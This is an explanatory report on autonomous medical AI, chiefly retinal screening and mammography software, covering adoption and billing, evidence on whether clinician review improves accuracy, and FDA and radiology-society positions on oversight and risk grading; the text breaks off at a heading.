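Buyers and researchers rarely list a lack of explanation for results among the obstacles. Shah and colleagues name cost, awareness, integration and the limited number of authorized cameras. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2026 review, names record integration, training, image quality and payment. KFF Health News adds regulation and concerns about equity. One Spanish hospital, however, complained that few products explained their results or enhanced the images, which suggests that it expected a person to look at them.

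Signs of the worry appear elsewhere. At Goldstein's centres, the company taught doctors how the algorithm works so that they would trust it more. In surveys cited by the 2026 review, patients and practitioners in England's eye screening programme and in poorer countries supported AI on condition that humans kept oversight. In a 2026 American Medical Association survey cited by Pajerowski, 40% of physicians said they were both excited and concerned about AI, and their leading concerns included privacy and the relationship with patients.

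Most of these lists come from people who study or sell the systems. Apart from the Spanish hospital, they include little about buyers who considered a system and rejected it. A doctor who distrusts the software may also find it easier to say that the camera is too expensive. At least one maker offers to accept liability for the software's errors, which addresses part of buyers' fear.

The growth of human remote reading is better evidence of what holds buyers back than the reasons people give. Clinics that use remote readers also need a camera, a trained operator and time in the visit, and they have the same trouble with small pupils. Those obstacles can't explain why human reading nearly tripled between 2021 and 2023 while autonomous reading stayed flat. The cause must be something that differs between the two, such as the software's price, the small number of cameras it works with, its restriction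 to one disease, or distrust. The billing data don't show which of these matter, and a few large programmes that expanded human reading could account for much of the difference.

### Assistive AI sells slowly too

One AI product that leaves the decision to a doctor sells much better than autonomous systems do. The software, which estimates blood flow in the coronary arteries from a CT scan, accounted for three quarters of the AI use that Zhang and colleagues found, and it reached nearly 100,000 people in Medicare by 2023. Buyers may be avoiding autonomy in particular, but this software also had its billing codes more than two years before retinal screening did, and hospitals can use it on scans they already take.

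Most other assistive AI earns little from insurers. Radiology Business' *Radiology dominates FDA-cleared AI, but reimbursement lags far behind* reports that only two newer imaging tools have permanent billing codes, both for the heart. According to AuntMinnie's *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims*, Medicare paid about a third of the claims radiologists submitted for AI software between 2018 and 2023. The comparison is rough because hospitals buy a lot of assistive AI out of their own budgets to save time, and those purchases don't appear in claims data.

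Medicare also pays more for the two heart tools than for the retinal exam. The second heart tool, which measures plaque in the arteries, got its permanent billing code in January 2026. Medicare sets fees in relative value units, and HIT Consultant reports 4.00 units for this test, including 0.85 for the physician's work. The retinal exam's 2023 payment was 1.35 units, with none for physician work.

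An older case shows how strongly payment can drive sales. Fooken and colleagues recount that software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms for radiologists spread after Medicare began paying for it in 2001, even though large studies found that it did not make diagnosis more accurate. Radiologists were already billing for reading mammograms, so the software added income to existing work, whereas code 92229 pays a family doctor to start doing something new.

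A lack of FDA permission or insurer contracts therefore no longer limits use. Pajerowski counts well over 200,000 provider groups with a negotiated rate for at least one AI service, but only about 1,000 billers a month in the claims sample. The sample covers only part of the market, so the real gap is smaller than 200 to one, but still very large. Low use shows that permission and a billing code were not enough to create a market at these prices. It doesn't show that clinics would have bought more if a doctor had checked each result, because that would have added to the cost.

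### The makers

Companies are still investing in retinal AI, though not always in the autonomous kind. Digital Diagnostics has the longest record and claims 1,000 clinics, but clinics can't judge its finances from that number. Eyenuk raised $26 million in 2022, bringing its total funding to more than $43 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Eyenuk, a global provider of AI-powered eye screenings, scores $26M*. iHealthScreen got its clearance in July 2026, too recently to have a sales record.

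AEYE Health is looking for customers outside doctors' offices. Ford Medical will distribute AEYE's system to pharmacies and other sites that do not provide emergency care, according to Retinal Physician's *Aeye Health Ford Medical Partnership*.

Optomed's accounts give the clearest view of sales, because it sells its Aurora camera with AEYE's software as a package. Its device revenue rose by 43% in 2025 to €7.6 million, more than half of it from the United States, according to its *Financial Statements Bulletin January–December 2025*. That figure includes cameras sold without AI, so sales of the autonomous package were smaller. In the first half of 2026, Optomed placed more of the AI packages in the United States while its ordinary camera sales fell. It halved its operating loss before depreciation, according to its *Half Year Report January–June 2026* (2026).

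Optain Health, which does not make any of the cleared autonomous systems, bought the EyePACS network of human readers. Optain had raised $26 million, and its own platform was running at 200 sites with more than 1,000 others planned (Fierce Healthcare, *Startup Optain Health acquires EyePACS to expand retinal screening in primary care*). Two large eye care companies have bought AI firms. Topcon, the camera maker, acquired RetInSight, whose software helps specialists follow retinal disease and plan treatment (Retinal Physician, *Topcon Healthcare Acquires RetInSight*). EssilorLuxottica bought RetinAI, which sells AI and data management for eye care (Bloomberg Law, *EssilorLuxottica Buys Eyecare AI, Data Management Firm RetinAI*, 2025). None of the three buyers acquired a maker of an FDA-cleared autonomous eye exam.

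## Would a clinician's check make these systems safer?

Only someone who can read a retinal photograph could usefully check the software's result. The family doctor who ordered the test usually can't, so the reviewer would have to be an eye specialist or a trained grader, probably working remotely. That person might catch some cases the software missed, notice another disease or realise that the patient should not have had the test. They might also approve the software's mistakes, or overrule it when it was right.

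### What a reviewer could catch

According to *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, human readers often make mistakes because of tiredness, distraction or lapses of perception, while AI often makes them on images unlike those it learned from. Their mistakes therefore overlap only partly, so a clinician checking the AI's results could catch some of its errors.

Clinicians reading retinal photographs can miss many of the same cases as the software. The expert graders in the LumineticsGo trial missed every eye with vision-threatening disease that the software missed.

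A reviewer may be more useful for catching other diseases. Among the 819 people analysed in the IDx-DR trial, the software did not flag six of the 11 with an enlarged optic cup. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that a third of people with an enlarged cup have some form of glaucoma, so about two people may have had glaucoma and received no referral. Another 26 people had drusen (pale deposits under the retina) or wasting of the retina's pigment layer, which can both be signs of macular degeneration. The software did not flag 13 of them, or 1.6% of everyone analysed, and some of those 13 may have needed preventive supplements.

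The trial found 13 such people, so the true rate can't be zero. Abràmoff and colleagues call these figures observations only, because the confidence intervals include zero, but that can't be right for the counts themselves. The main uncertainty is how many of the 13 had a disease that needed care.

The software flagged the other 13 people with drusen or wasting, but for diabetic retinopathy, so they would have reached a specialist partly by luck. It flagged half of this group, compared with 29% of all participants, perhaps because drusen can look like the exudates it searches for.

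A reviewer who spotted all of these signs would refer about 23 more people per 1,000 at the trial's rates. That is more than the 15 or so cases of retinopathy that IDx-DR would miss in a typical clinic, though many of the 23 would not need treatment. Abràmoff and colleagues point out that early detection has proven benefits for diabetic retinopathy but not yet for glaucoma or macular degeneration. A full eye exam would find more than a reviewer could see in a photograph, but many of these patients skip eye exams.

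A grader might recognise some patients outside the intended use, such as those with laser scars. But pregnancy and new floaters don't show in a photograph, so the clinic would still depend on the assistant's questions.

Clinicians can also take software outside its intended use. In comments to the US health department, the Radiological Society of North America, or RSNA (2026), reported that some practices use triage software, which is meant only to reorder the reading list, as a diagnostic aid. It also said that users need enough information to recognise when a tool is working outside its context.

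### When the pair does worse than the software

In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 120 have the disease, and IDx-DR finds 105 of them and misses 15. Suppose a reviewer also reads every set of photographs and makes the final decision. The rates in this table are invented.

| Reviewer | Missed cases caught | Correct positives overturned | Cases found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 105 |
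| Nearly always defers | 1 | 0 | 106 |
| Careful and independent | 6 | 3 | 108 |
| Independent but too confident | 6 | 16 | 95 |
| Can add referrals but not cancel them | 6 | 0 | 111 |

A reviewer increases the number of cases found only if the missed cases they catch outnumber the correct positives they overturn. The software has found seven times as many cases as it missed, so the reviewer's rate of overturning correct positives must be less than a seventh of their rate of catching misses. If the software had 95% sensitivity, that limit would be a nineteenth. This makes it hard for a reviewer with the final say to improve on software that already misses few cases.

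Overturning results also has a benefit, because many positive results are false alarms. But the LumineticsGo graders, who raised almost no false alarms, missed nine more eyes with vision-threatening disease than the software did.

The last row of the table looks best, but someone has to read 813 negative results to find six more patients, and would probably also flag some healthy people. A clinic could avoid much of that work by sending the reviewer only the negative results closest to the software's threshold. The current products report only a yes or no, so the maker would have to add a way to identify those results.

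### Deferring to wrong output

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested for it in 27 radiologists, who graded 50 mammograms for suspicion of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the researchers said was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

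| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group misread more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong. The experiment probably overstates the danger in practice. It had no unaided readings for comparison, so some of those mistakes might have happened anyway, and the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers. A wrong grade also doesn't always change what happens to the patient.

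Training doctors to use AI may not stop them from following its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) report a randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of instruction in using AI. The doctors worked through six written cases with advice from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained planted errors. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Many followed the flawed advice even though they had been taught to question the chatbot's output. The size of the effect may not carry over to images, since the trial used only written cases.

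Errors would be much rarer for a clinician reviewing retinal results than they were in either experiment, at about one in every 54 negative results. They would be far rarer still for a radiologist checking mammograms that software tags as normal. Staying alert is hard when a mistake may not appear for months.

The American College of Radiology (ACR, 2025) told the FDA that the number of alerts, reading cases in batches and working overnight all affect how often radiologists override AI, because of fatigue and automation bias. It added that radiologists can't easily validate some AI measurements, or would need more time to do so than daily practice allows.

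### Overruling right output

Radiologists can also trust AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), 180 radiologists assessed chest X-rays, with or without AI predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. Seeing the clinical history made them more accurate on average, but seeing the AI's predictions did not, even though the AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists.

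Agarwal and colleagues found that AI predictions helped radiologists when the AI was confident and did harm when it was unsure. The radiologists also gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own judgment. They treated agreement between the two as stronger evidence than it was, given that both judgments came from the same image. The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these habits, it is usually better to give a case to either the AI or a radiologist than to a radiologist with AI.

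A larger body of research also supports this. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from many fields and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The pair tended to outperform both when the person was better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A person who is better at the task is presumably also better at judging when to ignore the AI's advice.

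By that finding, the choice of reviewer matters more than whether there is a review. A family doctor is almost certainly worse than the software at reading retinas and would probably make the result worse or just approve it. A retina specialist might well improve it.

The best-known experiment on retinal images supports this. Sayres and colleagues (2019), in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading for Diabetic Retinopathy*, asked ten ophthalmologists to grade 1,796 photographs. They worked either unaided, with the grades predicted by Google's algorithm, or with those grades and a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the algorithm.

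| Condition | Sensitivity for moderate or worse retinopathy | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaided | 79.4% | 96.6% |
| With predicted grades | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| With grades and heatmap | 88.7% | 95.5% |

Retina specialists using the algorithm were more accurate than either the specialists or the algorithm alone. This is good evidence that a qualified reviewer can improve on the algorithm's accuracy. But the heatmaps made the ophthalmologists less accurate on patients without retinopathy, presumably because highlighting a healthy patch of retina made them suspect disease. Assistance also made them slower.

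Reviewers may lose some of their skill once they get used to the software. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced software that highlights growths on the screen. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% after it. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. If the effect is real, a reviewer who was better than the software at first may not stay better.

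### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest clinical evidence for keeping a radiologist involved comes from a randomized trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software scored the mammograms first, then one radiologist read those with lower scores and two read those with the highest. The software also marked suspicious areas for them.

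The programme detected 80.5% of cancers at screening with AI, compared with 73.8% without it, without increasing false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though that difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown that AI reduced reading workload by 44%.

This is much better evidence than the reader experiments, because the radiologists were making real decisions and the researchers counted the cancers that appeared later. It shows that AI with a radiologist can do better than two radiologists, since most women in the AI group had one human reader fewer than usual and the programme still found more cancer. The trial therefore supports replacing one of the two human checks. But because no group of women had AI alone, it doesn't show whether the remaining check makes the AI safer.

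Radiologists could still contribute a lot by deciding which women to recall, because software set to catch nearly every cancer raises many false alarms. They have much less to add on the mammograms that software classifies as clearly normal, which rule-out reading would close without a radiologist's review.

### What the radiology societies want

The ACR and RSNA objected to autonomous imaging AI in 2020. They wanted any such software to match the physicians it replaced, including in using context and spotting secondary findings. They told the FDA in a letter that this level of safety was "a long way off", according to Ridley's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*.

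Radiologists asked the FDA to wait until supervised AI was in wider use and its record was clear. Oakes (2020) reports in *Radiologists to FDA* that they wanted companies to test algorithms on data from several sites, with different patients, scanners and imaging procedures. Later field studies of retinal software suggest that this was reasonable.

The two societies made one exception in their letter, supporting autonomous software that looks for undiagnosed chronic disease, such as emphysema or osteoporosis, in scans taken for other reasons. They explained that radiologists often see these conditions, but the findings get buried in reports and never reach the patient's problem list. That slightly weakens their argument about secondary findings, since a reviewer who notices another disease helps only if somebody acts on it.

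The societies have softened since then, but not much. In January 2024, they joined three others in a statement on developing and using radiology AI, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *Global societies issue statement on use of radiology AI*. The statement includes ways to judge whether a tool is suitable for autonomous use, so they no longer treat the idea as too early to discuss. But in October 2025, the ACR (2025) told the White House's science office that "hypothetical autonomous AI systems" should operate only under the oversight of clinicians qualified to use them. It called these systems hypothetical even though Oxipit's autonomous chest X-ray software had held a European certificate for more than three years.

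The ACR's council made its view more formal in 2026 by approving the college's first practice parameter for imaging AI. In it, the ACR recommends that only physicians who could do the same work unaided, and can judge whether the output is right, should use an AI product. It also advises against storing or passing on AI results before such a physician has included them in the normal report. These recommendations would exclude software that reports normal X-rays without a physician. The document is guidance, not a legal standard, but the college has said it will base an accreditation programme on it. The ACR has now launched that programme and will start with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*).

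Radiologists have a financial as well as a professional interest in this position. The ACR (2026) told the health department that radiologists often spend extra time reviewing and validating AI output, and it wants Medicare to pay for that work. If review takes longer than reading without AI, a rule requiring review removes much of the reason to buy the software.

### The Harrison.ai decision

Harrison.ai, an Australian company that makes radiology AI, asked the FDA in October 2025 to relax premarket review for four types of software that detect, diagnose or prioritise findings on scans for a radiologist. Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* reports that a company with an earlier clearance for a similar product could have sold new products without another 510(k) application. In return, the company would have had to monitor them after launch, publish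 more information and train users.

As part of its case, the company argued that radiologists would readily detect any change in the software that affected safety, either by looking at the images or through routine testing.

On 1 April 2026, the FDA rejected arguments for exempting radiology AI from 510(k) review. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency said that for an individual patient, nobody may know whether the software, the clinician reading the image and the true diagnosis agree until a wrong result has already led to a misdiagnosis. In mammography, a physician often can't tell a correct positive from a false alarm without a biopsy. A radiologist who doubts the software must then either order a procedure the woman may not need or risk dismissing a cancer.

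In denying the exemption, the agency also found that success with one product doesn't show that a company can test the next one properly. Over several years, it had put on hold every application that it eventually cleared under one product code, each time partly because of weak test methods or results, even though many of the companies had earlier authorizations. It also cited the limits of monitoring after launch, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *This Week at FDA* that the agency concluded the law did not allow the exemption.

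Harrison.ai sees the same record of holds as a sign that the FDA demands the wrong evidence. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company supports a proposal to rely mainly on tests of the software alone, because clinicians "routinely verify and contextualize AI recommendations". These tests would replace slow, expensive studies in which many radiologists read the same cases with and without the software. In its comments on the petition, the ACR (2026) similarly suggested that if the law limited use to qualified readers, the FDA could consider accepting the software's own accuracy in place of proof that it improves readers' performance.

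A company runs a study with readers to find out whether they correct the software's errors, adopt them or add new ones. Skipping the study because readers will check the output is circular, since it assumes that their checks work. In Agarwal's experiment, the AI was more accurate than most of the 180 qualified radiologists, but on average they did no better with its help.

RSNA (2026) opposed the exemption on grounds close to the FDA's. It wrote that failures of radiology AI can be silent, appearing as missed findings or delayed diagnoses instead of an obvious malfunction. This is a strong argument for testing before sale, because a problem that the regulator misses may also go unnoticed in the clinic. But it is hard to square with RSNA's view that clinicians should bear the final responsibility, because their approval offers less protection than it appears to if trained readers can't be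 relied on to notice failures.

Reviewers can help, and the FDA did not deny this. A radiologist can see an obvious tumour that the software missed, and a group of readers can do better with software than without it even if none of them can tell which results are wrong. But the agency's argument gives no reason to demand less evidence when a person reviews the output. The company should have to show that the person and the software work well together, just as the makers of retinal systems had to show that their software works well alone.

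## Do higher stakes keep humans in the loop?

Many people expect that the more harm an AI error could do, the more likely a person is to review or approve each result before it takes effect. Few writers state this so directly, but some come close.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Developers can't test a complex model in every situation it will meet, and regulators such as the FDA slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control of AI and to spend more of their working time doing so. But they count audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs as control, so their argument doesn't require a person to approve every result. Vara's mammogram software, which stops closing cases at a site when its monitoring system finds a problem, might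 well meet their definition of control.

Radiology is the usual example. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because software would soon read scans better. Deena Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that American programmes offered a record number of radiology training posts in 2025. Mousa gives three reasons: software does worse in hospitals than in tests, regulators and insurers resist letting it work alone, and radiologists spend much of their time on other work. Of these, only the resistance from regulators and insurers has much to do with stakes.

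These arguments can be combined into a stronger claim, that people should stay in the loop longest where the stakes are highest, even as AI improves. An error that blinds or kills someone gives the regulator, the insurer and the doctor each a reason to want a person involved. Better average accuracy doesn't remove that reason, because they worry most about rare failures, which are the hardest to measure before a product goes on sale. The EU's AI Act follows a similar logic by requiring human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk.

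### The counterexamples

IDx-DR can miss diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness, and the FDA classed its software as the kind that could seriously injure a patient if it failed. The agency still allowed it to work without a clinician reading the images in 2018, when AI was far less capable than it is now. From 1998, American laboratories could sign off some cervical slides without anyone reading them, and Vara is now allowed to do the same with mammograms in Europe. The software can miss cancer in both cases.

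The FDA doesn't let radiology triage software take a scan out of the reading queue, while a European certificate allows Vara's software to close a case. Different stakes can't explain this, because a missed breast cancer is as dangerous in the United States as in Europe. The American restriction also applies to all radiology triage software, however serious or minor the finding it looks for.

Defenders of the claim could reply that these errors do less harm than the disease names suggest. To judge that reply, we have to separate the different things people mean by "stakes".

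### What counts as stakes

In February 2018, two months before it authorized IDx-DR, the FDA authorized Viz.ai software that checks CT scans of people who may be having a stroke for a blocked large artery. If the software detects a possible blockage, it alerts a stroke specialist, who looks at the images and decides what to do. The hospital's radiologist still reads the scan as usual. In *FDA permits marketing of AI software that autonomously detects diabetic retinopathy*, Muoio contrasted this tool, which highlights images for clinical attention, with the "strictly autonomous" IDx-DR.

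Accuracy doesn't explain the difference. Viz.ai's software had about 88% sensitivity and 90% specificity in its FDA submission, almost the same as IDx-DR's.

The table compares what would happen if software alone cleared a patient who had the disease. For stroke this is hypothetical, because Viz.ai's software doesn't clear anyone.

| | Retinal screening | Mammogram rule-out | Stroke detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
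| Severity | Possible loss of sight | Possible death from cancer | Disability or death |
| Reversibility | Lost sight often doesn't return, but most missed cases are early | Treatment may still work, but the cancer may have spread | Dead brain tissue doesn't recover |
| Time to correct the error | Usually months or longer | Months, sometimes longer | Minutes to hours |
| What might catch it | Next annual test, or symptoms | Next screening, or symptoms | Worsening symptoms, perhaps too late |
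| Care without the software | Often no eye exam that year | Usually two radiologists | A radiologist reads the scan |

Retinal screening has the lowest stakes on nearly every row. The later test is a weak safeguard, though, because the same algorithm may miss the same unchanged disease a year later. Stroke is at the other extreme. The neurologist Jeffrey Saver estimated that a typical large stroke destroys 1.9 million neurons a minute, so a correction the next morning would be nearly useless.

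So far this supports the claim, because the software with the most dangerous errors is the one that leaves the reading to specialists. Mammogram rule-out doesn't fit as well, since its errors can also be fatal. But the table doesn't show how often each error happens. In the PRAIM data, about one closed mammogram in 5,800 showed a cancer that radiologists found. For IDx-DR in an ordinary clinic, about one negative result in 54 would be wrong. At those rates, the two kinds of clearance would be equally risky per person only if a missed cancer did about 100 times as much harm as a missed case of retinopathy.

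IDx-DR might do that much harm, because most of the retinopathy it misses is at the lowest level that needs referral. Regulators in Europe and the United States have not published a common measure that would show whether it does.

The FDA may have kept specialists in stroke care because the stakes were high, or simply because they were already there. A hospital that can scan a stroke patient already has someone to read the scan, but it lacks time. In Viz.ai's data, the software alerted a specialist in about seven minutes on average, compared with nearly an hour by the usual route. The hospital gets that benefit without removing anybody. IDx-DR's benefit depends on working where nobody can read a retina, so requiring a reader would have cancelled much of it.

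### The care people would otherwise get

The comparison with existing care can be worked out for retinal screening. Suppose that 120 of 1,000 people with diabetes have more than mild retinopathy, half of those 120 attend an eye exam this year, and the examiner recognises the disease in 73% of those who attend. Existing care would then find about 44 people (120 × 0.5 × 0.73), who are already in an eye specialist's office.

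Now suppose family doctors screen all 1,000 with IDx-DR, which had a sensitivity of 87% in the trial. The software flags about 105 of the 120. If half of those go to a specialist, about 52 people reach care, eight more than before.

This advantage is small, and it disappears if follow-up falls below 42%. It also depends on whether the software replaces eye exams or only reaches people who would have skipped them:

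| Follow-up after a positive result | In care if software replaces eye exams | In care if software tests only those who skip them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 31 | 59 |
| 42% | 44 | 66 |
| 50% | 52 | 70 |
| 64% | 67 | 77 |

Without the software, the figure is 44 throughout. If the people who already see an eye doctor keep going, the software can only add to that number, so even poor follow-up leaves patients better off. But a quick test at the family doctor's could make the eye appointment seem unnecessary. At 30% follow-up, screening would do more harm than good if more than about 56% of regular attenders switched to the quick test.

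Attendance at eye exams matters just as much. If 80% of people already went, existing care would find about 70 of the 120, and the software, used as a replacement, would need 67% follow-up to match that. If only 15% went, as in the insurance data that Abràmoff's team cite, 13% follow-up would be enough. At 50% follow-up, the software would lose its advantage as a replacement once about 60% of people already went.

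Some of these assumptions favor existing care and others favor the software. The 73% is the highest of three older estimates for ophthalmologists. At the lowest, 33%, existing care would find only 20 people. But no clinic will screen everyone. If half of those flagged see a specialist, software that replaces eye exams has to reach 84% of patients to match existing care. People who skip eye exams may also be less likely to follow up on a positive result. The calculation counts everyone who reaches care, whether or not they keep their sight.

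The figures would be the same if a human reader were as accurate as the software and answered while the patient waited, so the calculation supports fast results in the family doctor's office more than it supports autonomy.

Requiring a human in the loop can raise the stakes if it stops people from being tested. This argument applies to people with diabetes who skip their eye exams. It is much weaker for European mammograms, which radiologists already read, although a severe shortage of radiologists could make it relevant there too.

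### The FDA's two scales

Regulators haven't always distinguished stakes from human involvement. In late 2017, the FDA published draft guidance that sorted clinical decision support software by how much a human was involved. Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer cited by Muoio, complained that the agency had ignored its duty to focus on the riskiest products.

On 18 August 2026, the FDA proposed grading the two separately. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, covers devices that use *generative AI*, which composes text, images or other new output. IDx-DR isn't generative, but the paper bears directly on the claim. The paper is not guidance or policy, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers to do what it describes.

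One scale covers what the software does. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), it has four levels:

- The software gives information without pointing to an action, such as a score for the risk of heart disease.
- It gives information that directs someone to act, such as urging a patient to seek emergency care.
- It acts under a clinician's supervision.
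- It acts entirely on its own.

The other scale covers how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

Two of the FDA's examples show why it wants both scales. In one, software prescribes antibiotics for a patient with confirmed strep throat. In the other, software starts the orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke. Both act alone, but the FDA places the stroke software higher. An unneeded antibiotic can cause side effects, whereas a clot-dissolving drug given to the wrong patient can cause a fatal bleed in the brain.

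Software that only gives advice can also rank high on the harm scale. Advice about chest pain or changing a dose of long-acting insulin ranks well above advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that more specific or personal output can be more directive, even without words such as "should". According to Innolitics, adding a line that tells the patient to talk to a doctor doesn't make the output less directive.

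The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the same output may also carry a different risk for a patient than for a professional, or for a generalist than for a specialist. IDx-DR gives its results to generalists. It would probably count as directing action, the second of the four levels, because it recommends a next step but leaves people to take it.

In the FDA's proposal, risk rises along both scales, and the agency suggests that more risk could call for more evidence and closer monitoring. It doesn't say that every high-risk function needs a human to approve its output. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the agency hasn't said how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid matches the three existing device classes. A company with a product near the top of both scales therefore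 can't tell whether the FDA would require a bigger trial or a supervising doctor.

### Testing software like a doctor

IDx-DR can give only two results, so IDx could measure its accuracy in one trial. A chatbot can receive so many different questions, and answer each in so many ways, that no trial could cover them all. The FDA reasons that nobody tests doctors on every case they might see either, and suggests judging generative devices by competence, as medical schools and licensing boards judge doctors.

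The company would first *benchmark* the finished product by running many standard tests without patients. Innolitics lists ten areas to test. Three concern safety, such as recognising an emergency, staying within the product's purpose and admitting uncertainty. Sending everyone to the emergency department or falsely reassuring someone would count as a failure. Four concern clinical skill, including drug doses and follow-up questions, and two concern whether performance holds up with different wording and different groups of patients. The last applies only to software that carries out tasks in several steps.

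Then comes *clinical confirmation*, for which the FDA describes five methods in order of rigour:

1. The company runs the product on records of past patients.
2. The product runs in a clinic, but staff don't see its output.
3. Trained actors play patients.
4. Clinicians judge how the product handled real cases.
5. Researchers follow patients who use it, sometimes in a randomized trial.

Not every product would need the last of these. According to Wilson Sonsini, the FDA also asks whether to compare some products with the care patients would otherwise get, such as a delayed specialist review or no care at all. IDx-DR would do better in that comparison than in one with a specialist who has ideal images. The FDA suggests that other cases may call for testing the human and the AI together, which makes sense given how poorly some people use AI advice.

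The comparison with doctors has limits. A doctor who passes the exams then works under supervision for years, and a mistake affects one patient at a time. Software that passes can go to every clinic on the same day. If the test questions are public, they may also have been in the model's training data, a problem the FDA acknowledges.

The agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the company monitors it more closely afterwards. Companies could repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review samples of real output, and watch for changes in the patients or the underlying model. The consultancy Innolitics strongly supports this trade-off, which its author has advocated since 2024, but it also sells help with designing such tests. Monitoring is a good substitute only when errors show up quickly, and a regulator can't judge that from the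 stakes alone. Someone may notice an absurd dose from a chatbot within a day, whereas a diseased retina wrongly cleared as healthy can go unnoticed for a year or more.

### The replies

In its comments on the paper, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the two scales a "meaningful conceptual advance" but asked the FDA to refine them. It also wanted the rules to exclude software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a medical device. Groups representing doctors and hospitals focused on holding developers accountable.

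The medical ethicist Kellie Owens told MedTech Dive that current monitoring standards are looser than they should be, and that vendors don't always keep their products working well. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer, expects the FDA to rely heavily on companies to report on their own products. If both are right, the trade between testing and monitoring would depend on the companies, which have the most to lose from reporting problems. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots even when companies don't market them for health. Many of the highest-stakes conversations about health may be happening with these chatbots, without a clinician or FDA review.

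### UpDoc and the insulin dose

In June 2026, UpDoc, a company based at Stanford, announced that the FDA had cleared its diabetes app. The company described the app as the first cleared medical software to use large language models that talk to patients, according to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*. Three months later, a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorized any device enabled by generative AI.

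Both statements can be true, because they describe different parts of the product. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, for the clearance of 23 December 2025, never mentions a language model or generative AI. It describes a clinical service and a separate "Conversation Service", through which patients can report their blood sugar, meals and symptoms by voice or text. The app calculates insulin instructions from settings the patient's clinician chooses, and any later update must keep the dosing logic *deterministic*, so that the same inputs always give the same dose. Most likely, the FDA cleared a dose calculator with a conversational front end, and UpDoc uses a language model for the conversation.

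When the company made its announcement, Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) left open whether the announcement referred to this clearance or to a newer one with more AI. The health department's September statement makes a newer generative clearance unlikely.

Even without generative AI, UpDoc is harder to reconcile with the claim than IDx-DR. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar within hours, and no clinician has to approve each new dose. The clinician sets the plan in advance, and the FDA says a single adjustment can't raise or lower the dose by more than 20% by default. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells them to get medical help. Repeated dose decreases trigger a clinician review.

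The FDA cleared the app based on tests of the software, its security and how people used it, without clinical testing. The agency could do this because an earlier dose calculator, d-Nav, already worked in much the same way. In September 2026, it also cleared DreaMed's MODI, which adjusts doses directly for people who inject insulin for type 2 diabetes (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Clears DreaMed MODI*).

People still control these doses, mostly by setting limits beforehand. Those limits don't fully prevent errors in the conversation. If the language model records a blood sugar of 80 as 180, the calculator will apply the correct rule to the wrong number. UpDoc's chief executive says the product isn't an "AI doctor", according to Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026). Steptoe expects later companies to give the model a little more of the decision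 each time.

### Utah and TEMPO

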